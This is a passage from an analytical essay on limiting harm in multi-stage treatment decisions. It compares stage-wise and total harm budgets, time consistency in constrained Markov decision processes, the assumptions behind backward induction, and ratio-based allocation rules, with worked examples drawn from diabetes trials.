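If the harm in the two-stage example is death, patients who die at stage 1 get no benefit at stage 2, however safe it is. With strong treatment followed by mild, the average benefit falls from 6 to 5.9, because a tenth of the patients miss a stage 2 benefit of 1. With strong treatment for half the patients at each stage, it falls from 5 to 4.88. Counting the lost second stage therefore does not favour the stage limits here. Perversely, deaths at stage 1 also make the total budget easier to meet, because the dead cannot be harmed again. Strong treatment followed by mild leads to an expected 0.118 deaths per patient, slightly below the 0.12 allowed.

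A patient with more to look forward to loses more by dying. If the later stages are worth 50 units of benefit to a survivor, the extra 0.08 risk of death from strong treatment at stage 1 reduces the expected benefit by 0.08 × 50 = 4 units, which cancels the treatment's whole advantage. A patient who dies at the last stage loses no later treatment benefits, but still loses the years that would have followed. A decision-maker who counts all these losses will therefore avoid early deaths without needing a stage limit.

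The losses from earlier harm are hard to value in practice, and a limit may be easier to agree on. The argument then supports a lower limit at early stages and a separate limit for irreversible harm, but not equal limits across stages on a count of events that weighs a death the same as a brief spell of shakiness.

Most hypoglycaemia is reversible. *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes* describes full recovery as usual in type 1 patients, even after seizures or coma. Irreversible brain injury is rare and typically follows more than six hours of low blood sugar, according to *Hypoglycemia-Induced Irreversible Brain Injury*. A limit on long episodes would address this danger more directly than a limit on the number of episodes.

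A short stage can also end before the worst harm appears. *DEVOTE 3* (Pieber, Marso and colleagues, 2017) followed 7,637 patients on insulin and found that those who had severe hypoglycaemia died at 2.5 times the rate of the others. The difference seemed largest in the first weeks but persisted for at least a year. In ADVANCE, among patients who died after severe hypoglycaemia, the median time to death was just over a year. If hypoglycaemia caused these deaths, a record of harm during a 24-week stage would miss many of them.

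### Time to discover a mistake

A limit on early harm also reduces the number of patients harmed before anyone notices a wrong estimate. Suppose strong treatment harms 20% of patients instead of the estimated 10%. Among 1,000 patients, strong treatment followed by mild harms about 200 at stage 1 and 20 at stage 2. Giving half the patients strong treatment and half mild at each stage harms about 110 at stage 1 and, if nobody notices the error, another 110 at stage 2, for the same total of 220.

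If doctors discover the error after stage 1 and apply the 0.06 limit with the corrected estimate, stage 2 harms about 60 patients and the total falls to 170. Under the other policy, they discover it too late, because they have already given all the strong treatment. This advantage of spreading risk over time was not included in the efficiency comparison, which was calculated as if the estimates were correct.

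The advantage depends on someone reviewing the results and acting on them, but it does not require equal limits. Among the first 100 patients on strong treatment, doctors would expect about 10 to be harmed and would see about 20, which is already good evidence of a mistake. They could start with a small group and expand it if the results were as expected. Doctors can learn about strong treatment only if some patients receive it, and a history-specific limit of 0.06 prevents this by giving everyone mild treatment.

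The review in ACCORD came much later than the end of a 24-week stage. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* gives the planned follow-up as 5.6 years. The trial ended intensive treatment after 3.6 years, when 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the control group. At a steady rate, about 33 and 26 would have died in the first 24 weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A review after a short stage works well for frequent harms that appear quickly, but it can miss a rise in rare ones.

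A tighter limit on hypoglycaemia would not necessarily have prevented the extra deaths in ACCORD either. Seaquist and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no connection between the extra severe episodes in the intensive group and the increase in deaths. Ferhatbegović and colleagues report that investigators identified hypoglycaemia as the definite cause of only one death in that group. The remaining patients were protected because someone was also counting deaths and had the authority to stop the intensive treatment.

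### Justifying a decision when it is made

A doctor who chooses a risky treatment today must be able to defend that choice today. Promising to be careful later is a poor defence, especially if a different doctor will make the later decision or the patient may leave before then. On this view, each decision needs a justification that does not rely on future caution.

A duty to justify each decision to the patient does not rule out high early risk. A surgeon can justify a dangerous operation beforehand by explaining what the patient stands to gain. But a low average risk across patients at the same stage does not justify the risk to a particular patient. In the earlier example with frail and robust patients, a stage limit of 0.06 allowed strong treatment for 100 frail patients who each faced a risk of 0.14. Their doctors could hardly defend this by pointing out that robust patients faced less.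 The duty therefore supports a history-specific limit, or a comparison of each patient's own expected benefit and harm.

An institution such as a health service has a different duty, which is to account for everyone it treats in a given period. It can check a stage limit as soon as the results for that period are in. If 100 of 1,000 patients suffer harm at stage 1, the service has almost certainly broken a stage limit of 0.06. But it may still meet a total budget of 0.12, so that budget alone gives an inspector no reason to intervene before stage 2.

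Of the five arguments, this institutional version most directly supports a ceiling on average harm at each stage. However, it concerns oversight and does not show that patients are better off. A service could also meet much of the same need for oversight by publishing at the start how much of the total budget it plans to use at each stage.

### Limits or a single score?

A decision-maker could respond to several of these arguments without setting any limits on harm, by subtracting harm from benefit in a single score. The penalty for harm could rise with severity, as in Lei and Qu's method, and irreversible harm could carry more weight.

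Liu and colleagues object that the weights in such scores are often subjective, but the same objection applies to their own limits. They set two of the DURABLE ceilings at the trial average, which is a convenient reference point but not a measure of how much harm is acceptable. The average depends partly on how many patients the trial's designers assigned to each treatment. If the designers had assigned fewer patients to the riskier insulin, the average and the ceilings would have been lower, with no change in the drugs or the patients.

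A limit also implies a weight on risk. In the two-stage example, someone might choose equal limits in order to treat the stages alike, and end up giving an injury at stage 1 twice the weight of the same injury at stage 2. The subjectivity objection therefore does not favour limits over scores. At most, a limit may be easier to discuss, since people can compare 60 injuries per 1,000 patients with current practice more easily than they can say how much weight injuries should have relative to blood sugar.

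The choice between a score and stage limits matters more when the facts change. A score with a weight of 40 at both stages leads to strong treatment for everyone at stage 1 and nobody at stage 2. If the added benefit of strong treatment at stage 2 rises from 2 to 4, the same score leads to strong treatment for everyone at both stages, and total expected harm rises from 0.12 to 0.20. Under the stage limits, it stays at 0.12. Liu and colleagues mean this when they say that a score cannot strictly control risk.

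A score can also be more cautious than stage limits. If the chance of harm from strong treatment rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the score rules it out at both stages, because the extra harm now outweighs the benefit. The stage limits still allow it for a quarter of the patients at each stage.

Another weakness of limits is that they ignore harm below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 0.10 and strong treatment adds only 0.1 units of benefit per patient. A rule that maximizes benefit under this ceiling gives everyone strong treatment, which causes about 80 extra injuries per 1,000 patients for a total gain of 100 units. If each injury instead carried a weight of 40, the same number of injuries would require a gain of 3,200 units.

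The two methods can be combined by putting a weight on all harm and setting a ceiling that no benefit can override. In the original example, with a weight of 40 and stage limits of 0.06, half the patients get strong treatment at stage 1 and nobody does at stage 2. Compared with using the limits alone, this reduces the benefit from 5 to 4 and the number of harmful events per 1,000 patients from 120 to about 80.

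## Does a total budget give consistent advice once decisions are under way?

In the two-stage example, the best policy under a total budget of 0.12 gives everyone strong treatment at stage 1 and mild treatment at stage 2. Suppose a new doctor takes over at stage 2 and applies the same budget of 0.12 to the rest of the treatment. Strong treatment for everyone at stage 2 has an expected harm of only 0.10, so the new doctor would switch to it. The switch would add 2 units of benefit per patient but raise total expected harm to 0.20. The plan that was best at the start is therefore no longer best at stage 2 when judged by the same standard.

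A plan is time consistent if it avoids this problem, so that a plan that is best at the start is still best, by the same standard, at every later point it can reach. Without limits on harm, the best plans have this property, which mathematicians call Bellman's principle. If $V^*(x)$ is the highest expected total benefit available from situation $x$, then

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \{\, r(x,a) + E[V^*(X')] \,\}$$

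where $r(x,a)$ is the immediate benefit of action $a$ and $X'$ is the situation that follows. The principle holds because parts of a plan can be replaced. If there were a better way to continue from some later point, one could put it into the original plan and improve the whole, so the original plan would not have been the best.

This argument fails when the limit applies to the whole sequence, because the better continuation may also cause more harm. Whether the limit allows that harm depends on the rest of the plan, including parts that no longer matter to the person making the decision.

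The new doctor's mistake is easy to correct by subtracting the 0.10 that stage 1 used from the budget. Only 0.02 is left, so mild treatment for everyone is again the best choice. The problem is harder when the decision-maker has not yet caused any harm.

### Haviv's example

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example of a process that runs indefinitely and may be in bad states at most 12.5% of the time, on average. With probability 1/2, it enters a chain of states that pays nothing and is bad 20% of the time. Otherwise, the decision-maker chooses between two other chains. One pays $10 per step, and the other pays $20 per step but is bad 10% of the time. The process never leaves a chain once it has entered it.

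A plan to choose the $20 chain would lead to bad states with an average frequency of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which is over the limit of 0.125. The $10 chain has few enough bad states to comply, so the best plan is to choose it. But someone who started at the choice with the same limit would take the $20 chain, since its frequency of bad states is only 0.10.

A decision-maker who reaches the choice knows that the process can no longer enter the chain that pays nothing, yet the bad states in that chain are the only reason to turn down the $20. Shapiro (2008) argues in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* that it is reasonable to want optimal decisions not to depend on scenarios already known to be impossible. He adds that a plan can fail this test and still be carried out, so the test is one consideration among others.

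Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal, but for a different limit. If $L$ is the frequency of bad states after the process reaches the choice, the original limit requires

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times L \le 0.125, \quad\text{so}\quad L \le 0.05$$

On this account, the process has already used 0.075 of the allowance before the choice. Only the $10 chain fits within the remaining 0.05, so the plan is best both at the start and at the choice.

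How convincing this is depends on what the two halves represent. Suppose they are two groups of 500 patients, and a health service has promised to keep average harm across all 1,000 at or below 0.125. The harm to the first group is real, and the service cannot give the second group the riskier treatment without breaking its promise. But if the process runs only once, a decision-maker who reaches the choice gives up $10 per step to offset harm that never happened. The best argument for doing so is that the decision-maker made a commitment, and anyone who expects to switch to the $20 chain cannot honestly promise an average of 0.125 at the start.

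### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues suspect that their reply would not satisfy Haviv, and they give a second example in which the adjusted limit becomes too loose. A person who may win a lottery wants to keep the chance of going broke before retirement at or below 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use these numbers for the same example:

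| Lottery | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander the money | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save it | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Don't buy one | 10 | 0.2 |

Suppose the chance of winning is 0.1. A plan to buy a yacht after losing would break the overall limit of 0.3, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Without the yacht, the losing branch adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the overall chance of going broke, which leaves 0.12 for the winning branch. Since that branch has a probability of only 0.1, the limit on the chance of going broke after a win is 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit does not restrict what the winner does. The best plan is to squander the money after a win, even though the winner is then certain to go broke, because the overall chance is still only 0.28. A winner who applied the original limit of 0.3 afresh would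 have to save instead.

If the chance of winning is $\varepsilon$, the limit after a win is $0.2 + 0.1/\varepsilon$, so the plan can include squandering whenever $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8. (Chong and colleagues put the cut-off at 1/11, but their formula gives 1/8.) The limit is looser in less likely situations.

For a safety rule, this is a worse fault than the one in Haviv's example, where the adjusted limit was stricter than it needed to be. Here, the adjusted limit leaves people with no protection because their situation is rare. Similarly, a total budget could permit a treatment that harms every patient in some group if the group is small enough.

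### Carrying the remaining budget forward

The usual fix is to make each decision depend on the remaining budget as well as the patient's history. *Beyond Hard Constraints*, a 2026 paper on software that learns from recorded data, defines safe states in terms of the budget, so the same state can be safe with a large remaining budget and unsafe with a small one. A driving system can also use its remaining budget to set a limit for the next step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions several related methods, including Sauté RL, which aims to stay within the budget every time and not just on average.

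The simplest way to keep track of a total budget is to subtract harm from it as it happens. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows why this helps, using an example in which the total must include at least one unit of safety. A coin toss gives the decision-maker one unit of either benefit or safety, and at the last step the decision-maker can take one more unit of either. Someone who remembers the toss can take whichever is missing and always end with one of each.

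Someone who doesn't remember the toss can choose safety half the time. If the coin is fair, the averages are the same, but a quarter of the time there is no safety at all. If the coin may be biased, guaranteeing even the average means giving up some benefit. When either side may have a probability of up to 0.6, for example, the guaranteed average benefit falls from 1 to at most 0.8.

Subtracting past harm doesn't help in Haviv's example, because no harm has happened when the choice arises. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, deal with this by letting the allowance $z_t$ change with each chance event:

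$$z_{t+1} = z_t + v_t, \qquad E[v_t \mid \text{history}] = 0$$

The harm at the end must not exceed the final allowance on any path. Since the changes in the allowance average zero, the final allowance averages the original limit, so average harm stays within that limit. Conversely, one can describe any plan that meets the limit in this way by letting $v_t$ be the change in expected final harm after each new event. In Haviv's example, the allowance rises from 0.125 to 0.2 if the process enters the chain that gives no reward, and falls to 0.05 if it reaches the choice.

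Bellman's principle applies again when the allowance is included as part of the situation. Carpentier and colleagues prove this for problems in which the chance events are independent and have finitely many outcomes. Working backward from the last stage then produces a plan that is optimal from every later situation and for every allowance.

The method was tested on a simulated dam that sells electricity over 12 periods and must finish at least half full with a probability of 0.9. It was compared with a rule that assigns a fixed value of 62.4 units of revenue to finishing at least half full. The two rules perform almost identically when they start from the beginning. When the dam instead starts at period 3 and is only a quarter full, the fixed-value rule reaches the target in 83.3% of simulated runs. The rule that carries the probability requirement forward reaches it in 90.2% of runs but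 earns about 5% less revenue.

The fixed-price rule is consistent in that it trades revenue against failure at the same rate throughout, but it doesn't maintain a 90% success rate from every starting point.

Carrying the allowance forward does not protect people in unlucky or unlikely situations. On some dry paths, the dam releases as much water as possible instead of refilling, because the requirement allows refilling to fail 10% of the time. Both rules lead to very similar paths.

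The method does not prevent squandering in the lottery example either. Chow and Pavone apply a version of it and mistakenly conclude that the best plan is to save whether one wins or loses. Squandering after a win meets their limit, since the overall chance of going broke is 0.28, and it raises average enjoyment from 12 to 14. For this better plan, their formula for updating the allowance gives 1.02 after a win and 0.22 after a loss, which average 0.3. A winner with an allowance of 1.02 can squander everything, so the plan is now time consistent but no safer.

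### Would a different measure of risk help?

Some inconsistencies come from how people measure risk. A common measure in finance, the average of the worst outcomes, can give conflicting results even when there is nothing to decide. Suppose the average of the worst two thirds of outcomes must not exceed 20. A chance event leads either to three equally likely levels of harm, 40, 0 and 0, or to a certain harm of 20. After the event, the average is 20 in both cases, which meets the limit. Before the event, if both cases are equally likely, there are six equally likely outcomes, and the worst two thirds are one of 40 and three of 20. Their average is 25, which exceeds the limit. Chow and Pavone describe a similar case.

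A nested measure avoids this conflict. One calculates the risk at the last stage for each history, treats the results as the outcomes of the stage before, and works back to the start. In the example, this gives 20 at both points. Shapiro shows that a plan that minimizes a nested measure is time consistent. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), within a standard class of measures that depend only on how likely each outcome is, only the ordinary average and the worst case give the same result whether one calculates them in steps or all at once.

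The ordinary average is therefore a consistent measure, and Haviv's limit applies to an average. The problem comes from the limit, so changing the measure does not address it. Chow and Pavone point out that a problem can be inconsistent even when both its objective and its limit use consistent measures. In Haviv's example, the average of 0.15 combines a frequency of 0.20 in one chain with 0.10 in another, and of these two frequencies only 0.20 is above the limit, so a plan can break a limit at the start and still comply from some later points.

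Changing the standard that applies later can also restore consistency. Shapiro and Li show how to construct later risk measures that keep a given plan optimal, as long as no other plan is uniformly better. Chong and colleagues do something similar when they lower the limit from 0.125 to 0.05. But if the later standard can be chosen to fit the plan, consistency is a weak test. Someone would still have to explain why the new standard is a good one, which is difficult when it limits the chance of going broke to 1.2, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

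### Limits for each history

History-specific limits are time consistent without adjustment. Each limit rules out certain actions after a particular history, whatever the plan does after other histories, so a doctor who reaches that history has the same options the planner expected. The planner can put any better permitted continuation into the original plan without breaking another limit, so Bellman's argument applies again. Haviv likewise found that limits on every path, instead of on the average over paths, do not violate Bellman's principle. In the lottery example, a limit of 0.3 after each outcome rules out both squandering and the yacht.

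In Haviv's example, however, no plan can keep the frequency at or below 0.125 on every path, because half the time chance leads to a chain with a frequency of 0.2. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest leaving that chain out and applying the limit only to the two chains that depend on the decision. The $20 chain is then acceptable both at the start and at the choice. But the overall frequency is 0.15, so this solution does not meet the original limit on the average.

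An exemption for unavoidable harm has to depend on earlier decisions too. Ganguly and Ghosh give an example that can be restated in terms of harm. The first decision is between a safe option, with no benefit and no harm, and a gamble. Half the time the gamble leads to one unit of benefit and no harm, and half the time to one unit of harm and no benefit. Someone who reaches the harmful state can no longer prevent the harm, but could have avoided it by refusing the gamble.

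If the exemption covered every state without a choice, the harm from the gamble would not count, however severe it was. A limit of half a unit on every path, by contrast, rules out the gamble, even though its expected harm is exactly half a unit and the safe option has no benefit. A reasonable exemption would cover only harm that no earlier decision could have prevented. The limit on the first decision would then have to count the harm that decision makes possible later.

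### Limits on the average at each stage

Stage limits can fail in the same way as a total budget, because they apply to harm averaged over histories. Suppose half of the patients reach stage 2 with a complication, and every available treatment harms 20% of them. The other half can have a mild treatment that harms 5% or a strong one that harms 10%. With a stage limit of 12.5%, the second group cannot all have the strong treatment, because the average harm across both groups would be 15%. If the same limit applied to the second group alone, they could all have it. The numbers are from Haviv, whose example uses chains instead of patients.

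The lottery example also applies to stage limits. If a tenth of patients arrive with some rare history, and the others face a risk of 0.2, a stage limit of 0.3 permits a treatment that harms every patient in the rare group.

Shapiro describes a related problem with plans that minimize the sum of separate risks for each stage, all measured from the start. When each risk is an average of the worst outcomes, later decisions depend on thresholds set at the start, which reflect every scenario, including those that have since become impossible. Under stage limits, the weight given to risk has a similar role. At stage 2, this weight depends on all the patients expected to arrive there, so one patient's treatment can depend on how many others have complications.

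Stage limits do solve the new doctor's problem. If the doctor takes over all the patients at stage 2 and applies the limit of 0.06 afresh, the best policy is to give half of them strong treatment, as the original plan intended. Harm at stage 1 does not use up the allowance for stage 2, so a better continuation for the whole group would also have improved the original plan. A health service that plans for everyone can therefore apply stage limits consistently without the running total of past harm that a total budget would require. The inconsistency returns when a doctor applies the same limit only to patients with one particular history.

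## What assumption lets each stage be solved separately?

In the two-stage example, a doctor could find the best treatment for stage 2 without knowing what happened at stage 1. Under a limit of 0.06, half the patients could have strong treatment at stage 2, whatever they had received at stage 1. This was possible only because treatment at stage 1 had no effect on the chance of harm at stage 2.

Suppose instead that strong treatment at stage 1 leaves patients weaker and adds 0.04 to their chance of harm at stage 2. If a share $p_1$ of patients have strong treatment at stage 1 and a share $p_2$ at stage 2, then

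$$E[R_2] = 0.02 + 0.04\,p_1 + 0.08\,p_2$$

If everyone had mild treatment at stage 1, the limit allows strong treatment for half of the patients at stage 2, but if half had strong treatment at stage 1, the limit allows it for only a quarter at stage 2. The doctor therefore cannot solve stage 2 until someone has chosen the policy for stage 1.

We also cannot choose the stage 1 policy in isolation, because each strong treatment at stage 1 uses some of the harm allowed at stage 2. The best policy gives strong treatment to half of the patients at stage 1 and a quarter at stage 2, for a benefit of 4.5. To find this policy by looking at stage 1, we have to count the 0.04 of later harm at the stage 2 rate of 25 units of benefit per unit of harm, which reduces the advantage of strong treatment from 4 units to 3.

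With more stages and more varied patients, the usual method is backward induction. As Wang and Tom describe it, one starts at the last stage, picks the best treatment for each history, and records the benefit that patients with that history can expect. The stage before then uses these expected benefits as its outcome, and so on back to the first stage. Without a limit on harm, the best treatment for a history is the same whether that history is common or rare. But a stage limit applies to the average harm over all histories, so the best treatment for one history can depend on how common each history is, which earlier treatment can change.

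Liu and colleagues add one assumption about harm to three that statisticians already make when they study treatment sequences, so that they can solve each stage separately. If there were only a few possible histories, one could solve all the stages together, for example with a linear program. But they used 20 characteristics of each DURABLE patient at the first stage alone, which creates too many possible histories for that approach.

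### The four assumptions

The assumptions concern the results patients would have had under treatments they may not have received. Let $R_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the harm a patient would suffer at stage $t$ after receiving treatments $a_1$ to $a_t$, and let $Y_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the benefit. With two treatments at each stage, every patient has four possible values of harm at stage 2, one for each sequence of treatments, and a trial reveals only one of them.

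The assumption of no interference links these possible results to the recorded ones. If a patient received $a_1, \dots, a_t$, then

$$(Y_t, R_t) = \big(Y_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),\; R_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big)$$

A patient's results therefore depend on that patient's own treatments and not on anyone else's. Wang and Tom give vaccination against an infectious disease as a case where this can fail. It would also fail in a hospital that can handle 60 emergencies but not 100, because one patient's chance of survival would depend on how many others had risky treatment.

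The second assumption is no unmeasured confounding. Let $W_t$ stand for all the results a patient could still have from stage $t$ onward, under every possible sequence of treatments. The assumption requires

$$A_t \perp W_t \;\big|\; H_t$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among patients with the same history, those who get strong treatment must not differ systematically from the others in how they would respond. In an ordinary clinic, doctors might avoid strong treatment for patients who look frail without recording why. Strong treatment would then appear safer than it is.

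Positivity requires every treatment to be possible for every history. There must be constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ with

$$0 < c_1 \le p(A_t = \text{strong} \mid H_t) \le c_2 < 1$$

Otherwise, some kinds of patients in the data would never have received one of the treatments, and nobody could estimate its effect on them. A trial that randomizes patients at every stage satisfies both this assumption and the previous one. Liu and colleagues assume that the DURABLE patients who kept their first treatment at stage 2 were already on the best one, and they look for a stage 2 rule only for the rest.

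Lei and Qu, who limit total harm over two stages, make only these three assumptions. For separate limits, Liu and colleagues add the acute-risk assumption:

$$R_t(a_1, \dots, a_t) = R_t(a_t)$$

Changing any given patient's earlier treatment would not change the harm at stage $t$, as long as the treatment at stage $t$ stayed the same. The four possible values of harm at stage 2 therefore reduce to two, one for mild treatment and one for strong.

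Randomization doesn't guarantee this assumption, which is about how the treatment affects the body, but a trial can partly test it. If a coin toss decides every patient's treatment at both stages, the assumption implies that patients given mild treatment at stage 2 will have the same average harm at that stage whether they started with mild or strong treatment. A clear difference would refute the assumption. The averages could match even if the assumption is false, because an earlier treatment could raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others.

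### Harm can still depend on the patient's history

Liu and colleagues stress that harm can still depend on history under this assumption. Suppose again that half of the patients are frail, and that at either stage strong treatment harms 14% of frail patients and 6% of robust ones. If 1,000 patients have strong treatment at stage 1, it harms about 70 frail patients and 30 robust ones.

At stage 2, strong treatment would harm about 11.6% of those 100 patients, compared with 9.8% of the other 900. Harm at stage 1 predicts harm at stage 2 because it is a sign of frailty. But each patient's own risk at stage 2 is the same as if they had started with mild treatment, so the acute-risk assumption holds. The assumption would fail if the first episode itself made a second more likely. Repeated hypoglycaemia can do this by dulling a patient's warning symptoms.

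The assumption also doesn't restrict benefit. A patient's response to treatment at stage 2 can depend on every earlier treatment, so a good policy still has to account for how each treatment affects later responses.

### From a product of weights to a single weight

To find the average harm under a policy, Liu and colleagues start with the trial patients who happened to receive the treatments the policy would have picked. In a two-stage trial with a fair coin toss at each stage, about 250 of 1,000 patients match the policy at both stages. Each of them counts four times, to stand in for the 750 who don't match. In general, a patient's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatments received:

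$$E^D[R_t] = E\left[ R_t \prod_{s=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_s = D_s(H_s)\}}{p(A_s \mid H_s)} \right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{A_s = D_s(H_s)\}$ is 1 if the patient's treatment at stage $s$ matches the policy and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch makes the product zero. This equation requires only the first three assumptions.

The stages after $t$ drop out of the product. Take patients who have the same history at some later stage, and suppose 40% of them receive the treatment the policy would pick. Those patients each have a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the others have a factor of 0, so the average factor is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The harm at stage $t$ is already part of the history by then, so multiplying by this factor doesn't change the average harm. The remaining average is $E[R_t(D_1, \dots, D_t)]$, the average harm at stage $t$ when the policy has made every decision up to and including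 that stage.

Liu and colleagues then use the acute-risk assumption to remove the earlier decisions, and write the result as a weighted average again:

$$E[R_t(D_1, \dots, D_t)] = E[R_t(D_t)] = E\left[ R_t\, \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = D_t(H_t)\}}{p(A_t \mid H_t)} \right]$$

The only rule in the last expression is the one for stage $t$, so if the equation is right, the limit at stage $t$ restricts only that rule. However, the step that removes the earlier decisions is doubtful when the rule uses information that earlier treatment can change.

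In the original two-stage example, both calculations give the same answer. For the policy of strong treatment followed by mild, the full product uses the patients who match the policy at both stages. There are about 250 of them, and about 5 are harmed at stage 2. Counting each four times gives 20 per 1,000, or 0.02. The single weight uses the patients who match the policy at stage 2. There are about 500 of them, and about 10 are harmed. Counting each twice also gives 20 per 1,000. The single weight uses twice as many patients, and with four stages it would use eight times as many.

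### Working backward from the last stage

With the limits separated, Liu and colleagues can apply backward induction. They define a pseudo-outcome for each stage:

$$Q_t = Y_t + U_{t+1}(H_{t+1})$$

Here $U_{t+1}(H_{t+1})$ is the total benefit a patient can expect from stage $t+1$ onward, given the history at that point and the best permitted rules for the remaining stages. No benefit accrues after the last stage, so $Q_T = Y_T$.

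The procedure starts at stage $T$ by choosing the rule with the highest average benefit among those that keep harm within $\tau_T$. This rule determines $U_T$ for every history. At stage $T-1$, the procedure chooses the rule with the highest average $Q_{T-1}$ among those that keep harm within $\tau_{T-1}$, and it continues in the same way back to stage 1. Each step has one decision, one outcome to maximize and one limit.

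Suppose that starting with mild treatment preserves a patient's response to later treatment, adding 5 units to the benefit at stage 2 whichever treatment follows. The extra benefit doesn't affect the choice at stage 2, so half of the patients still have strong treatment there. Without the extra benefit, a patient can expect (3 + 1)/2 = 2 units at stage 2. The average pseudo-outcome at stage 1 is therefore 5 + 2 = 7 for strong treatment and 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 for mild. A doctor who looked only at the immediate benefit would give strong treatment to as many patients as the limit allowed, but mild treatment is better for all of them.

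### The rule for one stage

Within one stage, the problem is to decide who should have the stronger treatment when the limit doesn't allow it for everyone. Wang, Fu and Zeng (2018), in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk*, solved this problem for a single decision, and the paper on separate limits builds on their result. For patients with history $h$, let

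$$\delta_Q(h) = E[Q_t \mid h, \text{strong}] - E[Q_t \mid h, \text{mild}]$$

$$\delta_R(h) = E[R_t \mid h, \text{strong}] - E[R_t \mid h, \text{mild}]$$

These are the gain from strong treatment and the harm it adds. For some patients, one treatment may have both the higher benefit and the lower harm. Those patients should have that treatment whatever the limit, since it also leaves more of the allowed harm for other patients.

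The remaining patients face a real trade-off. Suppose strong treatment adds harm for all of them, and a rule gives it to patients who gain 20 units per unit of added harm while denying it to patients who would gain 100. Moving 0.01 of expected harm from the first group to the second would lose 0.2 units of benefit and gain 1, with no change in total harm. A rule that leaves such an exchange open is not the best one. The best rule therefore gives strong treatment in order of gain per unit of added harm, until it reaches the limit:

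$$\text{give strong treatment if}\quad \frac{\delta_Q(h)}{\delta_R(h)} > \lambda$$

The cut-off $\lambda$ is the minimum added benefit required per unit of added harm at that stage, and one sets it so that expected harm exactly equals the limit. Subtracting $\lambda$ times each patient's added harm from the added benefit leads to the same rule, because $\delta_Q(h) - \lambda\,\delta_R(h)$ is positive exactly when the ratio is above $\lambda$. Wang, in *Statistical Learning Methods for Optimizing Personalized Treatments*, compares the problem to designing a statistical test with a fixed rate of false alarms. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test raises the alarm for the observations that most strongly favour the alternative over the standard hypothesis, until it reaches the permitted rate.

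The same rule applies to other scarce resources. In *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021) describe a hospital with too few intensive care beds. Admission raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for one type of patient, who stays 20 days, and by 5 points for another, who stays 5 days. With 100 beds, admitting only the first type saves an average of 0.5 lives a day, and admitting only the second saves 1. Admitting the second type saves more lives because each bed can serve four of them in the time it would serve one patient of the first type.

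They also point out that the ratio has to be the average gain divided by the average added harm, not the average of individual ratios. Suppose a group contains two kinds of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. Strong treatment gives every patient a gain of 1 unit, but adds 0.01 of harm for half of them and 0.19 for the rest. The individual ratios are 100 and about 5, which average about 53. But treating the whole group adds an average of 0.10 of harm per patient for a gain of 1, so the group's ratio is 10.

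### An example with three groups

Suppose a stage has 900 patients in three equal groups. Mild treatment harms 2% of them, and the limit on expected harm is 0.05.

| Group | Gain from strong treatment | Added harm | Gain per unit of added harm | Share given strong treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 60 | half |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 100 | all |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | none |

If everyone had mild treatment, about 18 patients would be harmed. The limit is 45, so strong treatment can add 27. Group 2 comes first because it has the highest ratio, and giving all 300 of its patients strong treatment adds 12 harmed patients. That leaves 15 for group 1, which is next. Strong treatment raises each group 1 patient's chance of harm by 0.10, so 150 of them can have it. This reaches the limit, so everyone in group 3 has mild treatment.

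The cut-off is 60, the ratio for group 1, where only some patients receive strong treatment. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would allow 9 more patients to be harmed, so 90 more patients in group 1 could receive strong treatment. The average benefit would rise by 90 × 6 / 900 = 0.6, which is 60 times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

Qiu, Carone and Luedtke (2022), in *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints*, give a formula for the share treated at the cut-off. One subtracts from the limit the harm that occurs anyway and the harm added by treating everyone above the cut-off. Dividing what is left by the harm that treating everyone at the cut-off would add gives

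$$\frac{0.05 - 0.02 - 0.04/3}{0.10/3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The rule adds an average of (1,200 + 900)/900 ≈ 2.33 units of benefit per patient. Two simpler rules add less benefit under the same limit. If strong treatment goes first to the patients who gain most from it, only 270 patients in group 1 receive it, and the average gain is 1.8 units per patient. If it goes first to those for whom it adds the least harm, all of groups 2 and 3 receive it, and the average gain is about 1.67.

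### Why the ratio has to vary continuously

The solution to this example uses a lottery within group 1. The policies that Liu and colleagues consider have no lotteries, since each history leads to one definite treatment. Without a lottery, no cut-off makes expected harm equal to 0.05:

| Cut-off | Groups given strong treatment | Expected harm | Average added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.083 | 3.67 |
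| From 20 to just below 60 | 1 and 2 | 0.067 | 3.33 |
| From 60 to just below 100 | 2 | 0.033 | 1.33 |
| 100 or more | None | 0.020 | 0 |

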